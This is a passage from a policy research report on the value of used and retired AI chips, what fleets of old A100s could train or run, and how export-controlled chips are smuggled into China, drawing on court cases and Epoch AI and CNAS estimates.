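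Nvidia also has an interest in high values for old chips, because lenders are more willing to finance new chips that they expect to hold their value. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the price of renting an H100 had risen 20 percent since January and that of an A100 nearly 15 percent. In November, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, she said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original price, but she gave no average.

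### How long the chips last

The best-known figures on chip failure come from Meta, which used 16,384 H100s for 54 days to train its model Llama 3 405B. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, including 148 times because of faulty GPUs. Philpot estimates a failure rate of about 9 percent a year from this, but 148 failures in 54 days is about 6 percent a year. The higher rate would require about 220 failures, so it presumably includes faults in the chips' memory, which Meta counted separately.

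If either rate stayed constant, most chips would still work when their first data center replaced them. After five years, 73 percent would still work at an annual failure rate of 6 percent, and 62 percent at a rate of 9 percent. These estimates are rough because technicians can repair some faults, which would raise these shares, while wear might make old chips fail more often. Meta's chips were also new and under heavy load, and nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for chips in their sixth or seventh year of use. According to IntuitionLabs, Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 gives neither an expected service life nor an average time between failures.

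A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, a period sometimes mistaken for how long the hardware physically lasts. Each year's share of the cost, called depreciation, reduces the company's reported profit. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, lengthened the period for servers from four years to six. Amazon went from five years to six in January 2024, then back to five for some equipment a year later, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years in 2025, which cut its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion. Among the neoclouds, Nebius uses four years, Lambda five and CoreWeave six.

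The companies changed the accounting lives of similar equipment in opposite directions at about the same time, so these periods reflect business judgment more than engineering. They also cover servers and networking equipment as a whole. When a chip reaches the end of its accounting life, its owner has finished writing off its cost but may still earn money from it.

Actual service has often been longer. Microsoft retired its K80, P100 and P40 chips in 2023, seven to nine years after Nvidia launched them. Its V100 service lasted about seven and a half years. These figures are upper limits on how long individual chips were used, because Microsoft may have bought many of them years after launch. The T4, a small Nvidia chip from 2018, still rented for about 15 cents an hour in early 2026.

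### How new generations affect the value of old chips

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, argues in CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* that the used market cannot support the values that companies assume for older chips. When he wrote, Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-center products a year, and the market for older chips was much smaller. Most businesses rent computing power and have no use for their own chips. Running the chips requires power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that have old chips to sell.

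He thinks timing makes the problem worse. A new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, and the market has to absorb the old chips before the next wave. Each generation also does more work per watt, so a data center with a fixed power supply can earn more by replacing its old chips. Once the electricity to run a chip costs more than the chip can earn, the chip is worth almost nothing. Introl recalls a similar remark by Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once the next generation was shipping in volume.

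Kshirsagar reasoned that if demand for old chips were strong, they would rent for enough to repay their cost. In December 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8, and an A100 rented for $1.35. He concluded that rents barely covered running costs.

Rents then rose. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps customers find chips to rent, surveys more than 100 companies in the market. It found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. When the firm tried to rent just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. AI developers were renewing leases on old chips even as they installed new ones, which kept the old ones off the market.

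Kress's explanation is that people used more AI because it became cheaper. The price of tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure output, fell by almost 60 percent between May and November 2026. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, grew to 3.5 times its earlier level in three months. New hardware was also in short supply. MPAK adds that Nvidia now sells accelerators mostly in complete systems that cost millions of dollars, so buyers with smaller budgets are left to compete for older cards.

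Scarce electricity could lead data centers to replace old chips sooner or later than they otherwise would. Kshirsagar expects sooner, because new chips do more computation per watt. Barkr argues for later, because delays in connecting new data centers to the grid make a chip that is already running worth more than one in a warehouse. Which effect is stronger depends on whether operators can get new chips. Those who cannot will keep their old ones running, while those who have new chips but no spare power will remove old ones to free up electricity.

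During 2026 the chip shortage had the stronger effect, and the result of Kshirsagar's rental test counted against his view. His argument about volume is still unsettled. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, almost as much as the annual figure he cited. The chips it is selling now will eventually need new uses or new owners, and nobody knows whether demand will still be this strong then.

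### How many chips owners retire each year

Nobody appears to publish a count of the AI chips that owners retire each year, or of how many they resell, dismantle or shred. Standard Mobile Company puts the resale value of chips displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. Even if the estimate is right, the number of chips depends heavily on the price assumed for each one. At the company's own A100 prices, $4.2 billion would buy between 930,000 and 1.5 million chips, but at Harrison's prices for retired H100s, only 210,000 to 280,000. The chips displaced over the two years would therefore equal between 1 and 7 percent of the world total of 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten give.

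Broader statistics do not narrow the range. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate by the market research firm Grand View Research that the whole IT disposal business was worth $28.3 billion in 2025, but that figure includes office computers and every other kind of IT equipment. Sales of new chips show only how many could be retired later. Philpot estimates that the large cloud companies spend more than $300 billion a year on GPUs, at an average of about $35,000 each. Millions of these chips would reach the used market each year between 2028 and 2030 if the companies replaced them after three or four years, but most would not arrive until the 2030s if the companies kept them for seven or eight years, as Microsoft did with some earlier models.

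## How much is an old AI chip worth to a buyer outside a cap?

An old AI chip can be worth more to a buyer who cannot get new ones than to its current owner. The owner could use the same electricity to run a newer chip, while the buyer may have no alternative. Old chips are good enough to run and adapt models that other developers have released. They could also train a model on the scale of some leading 2025 models, but the buyer would need tens of thousands of them, with the right servers and network.

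### When an owner replaces a chip

A data center has a fixed supply of power, and often of floor space, so every old chip takes up capacity that a newer one could use. Replacement pays when, for the same capacity:

R(new) − C(new) − K > R(old) − C(old)

Here R is yearly revenue and C is yearly running cost. K is the purchase cost of the new chips, minus what the old ones sell for, spread over the years the owner expects to use the new ones. The price the owner paid for the old chips does not appear, because keeping them will not recover it.

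Strong demand for used chips gives owners a reason to retire them sooner. Suppose a company has 7 kilowatts available for chips, enough for ten H100s or seven B200s at full power. An H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, and Digital Citizen reports B200 rates of $5.50 to $5.80 that year. At the lower B200 rate, switching would raise revenue from $27.40 to $38.50 an hour, or by about $97,000 a year if every chip were always rented. Seven new B200s would cost about $440,000, judging by the price of a new B300 server, so the extra revenue would take four and a half years to pay for them. Selling the ten H100s for $20,000 each would cut that to about two and a half years.

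K also depends on how long the new equipment lasts. In Epoch AI's breakdown of data-center costs, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. *CEO-DC* (2025), a study of when to upgrade data-center hardware, cites a recommendation to replace GPUs every two years because the energy efficiency of new GPUs in running models doubles every three years. Cloud companies have kept many chips much longer, partly because owners consider revenue as well as energy efficiency.

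An owner with power to spare can install new chips beside the old ones and keep both. An owner short of power can also keep both by running every chip below its maximum power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) finds that a cluster with a fixed power budget produces more in total when it contains more chips, each running at a lower limit. Each chip loses little output on work where it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. According to *The Joule Point* (2026), hourly billing discourages this practice, because customers who pay by the hour pay least with the settings that waste the most energy. A buyer who owns old chips outright and has little electricity would not face that problem.

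### Output per watt

The table compares the server versions of three NVIDIA chips. The A100 figures come from a data sheet by NVIDIA (2021) and the H100 figures from NVIDIA's product page. The B200 figures come from a summary by NVIDIA and SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA B200*. All speeds leave out sparsity, a technique that skips some zeros in the calculation and doubles the advertised speed.

| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 | B200 |
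|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 16-bit operations per second per watt (trillions) | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| 8-bit floating-point operations per second (trillions) | Not supported | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit floating-point operations per second (trillions) | Not supported | Not supported | 9,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 180 |
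| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Link to other chips in the server (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |

Per watt, a B200 does 2.9 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100 and 1.6 times as much as an H100. The practical gap is wider because many recent models store their parameters as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which the newer chips process faster. NVIDIA cites SemiAnalysis tests from April 2026 in which the open model GPT-OSS-120B cost about $0.09 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200. The two tests used different software, so the chips account for only part of the difference. SemiAnalysis also reports that Blackwell chips now generate 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier, but that gain includes a year of software progress. Some of that progress also helps old chips, as analysts at Alpine Macro argued about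 the A100 in Fortune (2025).

Under a capacity cap, the scarce resource would be counted operations instead of kilowatts, which could change how the chips rank. An A100 counts as only 0.32 H100-equivalents. At December 2025 rents of $1.35 an hour for an A100 and $2.10 for an H100, an A100 earned its owner about $4.30 an hour per H100-equivalent, twice as much as an H100. A B200, which rented for just under $5 an hour in January 2026, earned about $2.20 on the same basis. Customers pay for memory as well as arithmetic, and the 80-gigabyte A100 has as much memory as the H100. Three A100s cost more to run than one H100, which narrows the gap, and a cap would itself change rents. Still, an owner who rents out chips might prefer to keep A100s and sell H100s, so the surplus could include better chips than a ranking by age suggests.

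### What a buyer would pay

For the buyer, an old chip is worth the value of its future output minus the cost of running it. The buyer should pay no more than that, and less if another chip would do the same work more cheaply.

Electricity reduces this value only slightly. An A100 at full power uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $350 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $700 if servers and cooling double the consumption. Renting the same chip at the December 2025 rate would cost about $11,800 a year. A buyer who already has a suitable building and staff could therefore recover a price of $7,000 to $9,500 in less than a year of constant use.

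Kshirsagar notes on CITP Blog that few commercial buyers start from that position. But a government that wants its own AI systems might build a data center for old chips even if no company would profit from it.

An A100 is worth much less to a buyer who can get new chips. At the used prices above, an A100 costs $22 to $30 for each trillion 16-bit operations per second. For the same speed, a new B300, which matches the B200 at 16-bit, costs about $28, including its share of the server, and needs about a third of the electricity or a little more. A buyer who could get either would rarely choose A100s, except for work that needs their memory or precision. If an uncapped state could buy new chips without restriction, old ones would add little to what it could already do.

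Buyers without that access may be able to buy a domestic chip instead, and its price and performance would limit what they would pay for an old foreign one. China is the main example. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) forecast that Chinese chips would lag behind foreign ones for years. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips in China could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so some buyers valued foreign chips well above the normal price even though domestic ones were available. But most of that trade involved H100-class and newer chips, so the premium may not extend to A100s.

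### What 100,000 A100s could do

Suppose an uncapped actor obtains 100,000 A100s and trains a model on them for 90 days. Chips in training spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they reach 40 percent of their peak speed, a share known as utilization. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations

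The chips alone would draw 40 megawatts. Together they equal about 31,500 H100s, or 0.2 percent of the world's stock in early 2026.

The next table shows how many A100s would match the training compute of several recent models in 90 days at the same utilization. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a calculation from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's technical report. The developer trained the model's 49 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for any given token) on 33 trillion tokens, and a common rule puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. The other figures are estimates by Epoch AI, except Grok 4's, which comes from Epoch AI's summary of its research.

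| Model | Training operations | A100s needed for 90 days | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (main training stage) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 4 MW |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 35,000 | 14 MW |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 52,000 | 21 MW |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 155,000 | 62 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 515,000 | 206 MW |

Epoch AI labels its training compute figures for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 speculative, and its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. Even so, the total for the 100,000 A100s, just below 10²⁶ operations, falls clearly between the totals for the smaller and larger models of 2025. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate.

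Much smaller fleets would matter under the strictest proposed treaties. In 90 days, about 1,030 A100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, and about 10,300 could reach the limit of 10²⁵ that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Shipments of a few hundred servers would therefore be a concern under an agreement with a low training-run cap.

Newer chips would do the same work with much less electricity. At equal utilization, about 31,500 H100s drawing 22 megawatts would match the 100,000 A100s, as would 13,900 B200s drawing 14 megawatts. These figures exclude servers, networking and cooling. SemiAnalysis estimates that one B200 needs about 1.7 kilowatts with those included, which raises the B200 fleet's demand to 24 megawatts. If the A100s needed the same proportion of extra power, they would use 68 megawatts. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000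 chips from its newest generation, Rubin. On its figures, about 7,800 Rubin chips could do the work at under 20 megawatts, including their share of the site's other power use.

The A100s' extra power consumption would be more a nuisance than a barrier for a state with spare generating capacity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 100,000 A100s instead of the B200s for 90 days would add about $10 million in electricity costs, including power for the additional equipment, compared with $700 million to $950 million for the A100s themselves at the prices above. However, a large A100 site would be easier to find than a site that does the same work with newer chips.

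### What the total leaves out

The 40 percent utilization figure assumes that the buyer has complete servers. Nvidia sold the A100 both as a server module and as a loose card, with the same peak speed listed for each. Modules in a server exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second. Loose cards can reach that rate only in pairs and otherwise communicate at 64 gigabytes per second. Nvidia offers the full-speed links in servers with four or eight chips (NVIDIA, 2020). A buyer with 100,000 loose cards would have the same total peak speed as a buyer with 12,500 complete eight-chip servers, but could not use the chips nearly as well for a large training run. The buyer with complete servers would still need a fast network to join them.

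**Memory.** DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up at least 800 gigabytes at four bits each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two such servers, or three with the 40-gigabyte version. One server with eight B200s has about 1,440 gigabytes and can hold the whole model. Splitting a model between servers slows it down because data moves more slowly between servers than within one.

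**Failures and spare parts.** At annual failure rates of 6 to 9 percent, 16 to 25 of the 100,000 chips would fail every day. A developer can save the state of a training run and restart it after each failure, but needs working spares. Without a warranty or access to the manufacturer, the buyer would have to take parts from other servers. The failure rate could be much higher. CNAS cites data from Titan, an American supercomputer whose GPUs failed at about 28 percent a year, although their specification implied about 4 percent.

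NVIDIA still lists the A100 among the supported hardware for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But once the manufacturer or the developers of common AI software drop a chip, its users have to adapt new models themselves. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) describes how much work this takes. Huang, a researcher in Guangzhou, wanted to run a smaller DeepSeek model on AMD's MI250, an older chip that the available AMD version of the software did not support. An early attempt produced about 60 tokens a second, but the answers were wrong. One library returned zeros on this chip, and another part of the program put results in the wrong order. The first corrected version ran at only about 15 tokens a second. Months of rewriting raised the speed to about 74 tokens a second on half of the server's chips. The MI250 also lacks circuits for 4-bit numbers, so Huang wrote code to unpack the model's parameters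 as it ran.

### Training a leading model

Old chips are least suited to training leading models. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed fleet soon falls behind. A fleet of 100,000 A100s would need about 15 months to match the training compute of Grok 4, which was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary as of September 2026. Longer runs are an option, since Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training. But a model that takes 15 months to train would compete with models started later using better methods.

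Developers also need compute for more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) includes research and inference, as well as training, in its estimates of how much compute leading companies use. xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 21 times the computing power of the 100,000 A100s. A developer outside the cap could match a competitor's training run and still have far less compute for the experiments that improve the next model.

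A buyer could more realistically aim for a model somewhat behind the leaders. DeepSeek estimates in its report, based on its own tests, that the most capable version of V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning. The 9,600 A100s in the supercomputer for sale on eBay could in principle do the arithmetic for V4-Pro's main training stage in about 94 days.

That comparison makes the old chips look more capable than they are. It excludes later training, failed runs and experiments, and a model of this design needs heavy traffic between chips, which would probably push utilization on A100s below 40 percent. No developer appears to have reported training a comparable model on A100s in 2025 or 2026. CNAS judged in 2023 that training a leading model on older chips was possible in theory but slower and more expensive. How much slower it would be at this scale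 is still unsettled.

Better methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, before post-training, a newer model performs about as well as V4-Pro while activating 8 or 16 billion parameters instead of 49 billion. At 16 billion, each training token takes about a third as many operations. A fleet of old chips could therefore train better models each year, even as the leaders moved further ahead.

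### Adapting a released model

An uncapped actor does not have to train a model from scratch. DeepSeek has published the parameters of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, so anyone can download and modify these open-weight models. Further training on new examples, called fine-tuning, can specialize such a model for a language or task, or remove its safeguards.

Fine-tuning V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, on a billion tokens takes about 7.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single server with eight A100s could do that in about 22 hours at 40 percent utilization. Memory is the harder limit. Standard methods need about 16 bytes for each of the model's 284 billion parameters to store the parameters and the records used to update them, for a total of 4.5 terabytes, or at least 57 A100s. Methods that leave the original parameters fixed and train a small addition need far less memory and can fit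 the job on one or two servers.

A few dozen old chips are enough for modest fine-tuning, but a more ambitious program like DeepSeek's could occupy thousands. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. It then combined the specialists into one model. Producing the answers is ordinary inference, so old chips could do much of this work.

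### Running open-weight models

The best evidence for the value of old hardware concerns this use. Huang's finished system ran V4-Flash on one server with four MI250s, each containing two processors. It produced 89 tokens a second for a single request and 1,327 a second for 64 simultaneous requests. The rate for 64 requests was 830 a second, or about 72 million tokens a day, including the time when requests were starting or finishing. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks when allowed to reason at length, though it trails the larger V4-Pro on knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks.

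When Huang repeated the test, two of sixteen long prompts gave a different first token. Nobody tested the system with the full million tokens that the model can accept, and the result covers only one model on one server. But a thousand such servers, working separately, could answer 64,000 requests at once.

The main drawback of an older chip is its higher cost per token. The H100 cost nine cents per million tokens, four and a half times as much as the B200, and an A100 would probably cost more still. A commercial service would struggle to compete at those costs, but a government or criminal group with no access to newer chips would not need to compete. Loose cards are useful here too, because a small model fits on one or two of them and their slow links barely reduce its performance.

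## How do AI chips reach restricted countries, and how many of them are used?

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Most chips in the known cases seem to have been new, because the two largest cases involve companies that ordered from manufacturers. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many were second-hand. China resembles an uncapped actor in that it has strong demand for chips that their owners may not freely send there.

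### How diversion works

Exporters need a US license to send most leading AI chips to China, so a Chinese buyer who cannot get them legally needs someone else to place the order. A typical scheme has four steps:

1. A company in a country that may receive the chips orders servers from a manufacturer or dealer. It may be a working cloud provider or a shell company, which exists on paper but does little or no business.
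2. The company names itself or another customer as the end user, the party that will operate the chips.
3. A broker sends the servers on, often through another country and with paperwork that misdescribes them.
4. A reseller in China sells them to the real user.

Only the first three steps need to be secret. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so resellers can advertise openly. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that a search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for export-controlled chips.

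CNAS, a US think tank, considers two smuggling schemes most likely. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in several countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company with a data center to show inspectors, order large volumes directly from chip or server makers, and re-export some of the chips. Used chips fit the first scheme better because its suppliers are resellers.

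Smuggling can also start inside the United States, where sales need no export license. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a case in which prosecutors allege that straw purchasers, who buy for a hidden customer, claimed the chips were for users in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers at US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and declared the chips as generic computer parts. CNAS reports that other smugglers have labeled shipments as tea or toys.

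Much of the known traffic passes through Southeast Asia. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

### The main cases and their legal status

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, alleges that a front company bought far more servers than it could store or use and that most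 went on to China through brokers. It explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, in April and May 2025.

Prosecutors also allege that Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025, so that a US inspector would believe the real ones were still in storage. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies.

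Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The company, which is not a defendant, has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men.

**Hao Global.** Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in funding came by wire transfer from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing due in February 2026. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong in connection with the scheme. The allegations about relabeled chips come from the complaint against Gong.

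Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is suspected of sending AI chips to China because of a gap in its inventory. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at other sites.

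US authorities have investigated Megaspeed since 2024. American and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person in June 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, reports that the Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry and that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, on November 23, 2026. American companies now need a license to sell them anything covered by US export controls, and officials will normally refuse to grant one.

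Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the Entity List rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any diversion took place. Singapore earlier questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and found no basis for prosecution, but it is still investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law.

Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has already lost business because of the blacklisting. DayOne, a data-center operator, cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

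On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. In another case, prosecutors charged a Chinese national in connection with 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips.

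### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most detailed attempt to estimate how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so the study estimated the total twice, once from the supply side and once from the buyers' side. Each estimate used a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for the unknowns and recorded the spread of results.

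The diversion estimate begins with public allegations from 2024 and 2025. It leaves out known failures.

| Cases in Epoch AI's diversion count | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Seven cases counted as H100s, including Hao Global | About 28,000 | About 28,000 |
| Three cases involving only A100s | 466 | About 147 |
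| Total, as Epoch AI rounds it | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |

The researchers then lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected diversion. They assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips did. They also assumed that reporting in general is about 80 percent accurate.

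A simplified version of the calculation shows that the estimate depends most on the share of diversion that investigators and journalists are assumed to detect. The midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges, together with the other cases, come to about 191,000 H100-equivalents, and 80 percent of that is 153,000. If a quarter of all diversion is detected, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, the true total is about 610,000. It would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and 190,000 at 80 percent.

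Epoch AI uses that 10 to 80 percent range in its main text, though a note gives an upper figure of 60 percent. Neither is based on direct measurement. Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It argues that detection is easier than interception because catching a repeat smuggler often exposes earlier shipments. The Lui case supports the view that much was still hidden. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates his alleged exports to 2023 and 2024, but he was indicted five months after Epoch AI published its list.

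The full simulation of diversion gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and reporters for The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers that year, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Because some users arrange their own imports, it also assumed that these sellers handle only about 82 percent of smuggled chips. If 75 sellers moved 1,600 chips each, roughly the geometric mean of each range, they would have sold 120,000 chips in 2024, and total smuggling, including users' own imports, would have been about 146,000 chips.

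The researchers allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025. In those months, the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and smuggling increased. One seller reportedly moved almost $400 million worth of chips during that period.

The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. It could be too high if several brokers advertised the same chips, which is hard to rule out because few brokers let outsiders count their stock.

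Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, and arrived at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of China's total. At the top of the interval, smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese customers rent abroad.

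### How the other estimates compare

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China during 2024, and that the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, used that figure to project the flow for 2025. Epoch AI sets these results beside its own, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses:

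| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates are closer on the number of chips than on their total computing power, because Epoch AI assumes a newer mix of chips. ChinaTalk's total for both years is 452,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's.

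These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale estimate uses the CNAS method and several CNAS assumptions. All three rely on many of the same news reports. If those reports are wrong about how many chips a typical seller moves, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the most independent, since most of the chips it counts come from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which became public after CNAS published.

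In the online listings CNAS examined, sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. A Chinese start-up founder separately guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

The flow of smuggled chips may have been smaller in 2026. Epoch AI notes that investigators have disrupted several large operations and that US controls have loosened on paper, which would reduce the need to smuggle. James reported that A100 server prices in China had tripled by June 2026, which could reflect a fall in supply or a rise in demand.

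### What trade and purchase records add

C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for individual transactions instead of modeling a total. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Suppliers had included the chips in contracts worth millions of dollars.

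C4ADS used Southeast Asian trade data to trace 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. This average is close to the price of one refurbished server with eight H100s, so many of the shipments may have contained only a server or two. C4ADS also found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

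These totals are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate, partly because C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly. Chips that smugglers described as computer parts would not appear in the count. The findings are still useful because they come from routine records rather than criminal investigations, and they reveal a trade in small lots that the largest cases do not.

### Russia and Iran

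There appears to be no comparable estimate for Russia or Iran. In the best-known Russian case, Bloomberg News reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Servers of that type hold eight leading AI chips each, so the shipments could have included almost 9,000 chips. That is about as large as some of the medium-sized Chinese cases, and the servers also passed through a country that could legally buy them.

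No public case of that size seems to involve Iran. Some of the chips in the Hao Global case went to restricted destinations other than China and Hong Kong, but the Justice Department did not name those destinations in its announcement. Small shipments to Iran could easily go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that few chips have arrived.

### What the chip models reveal about age

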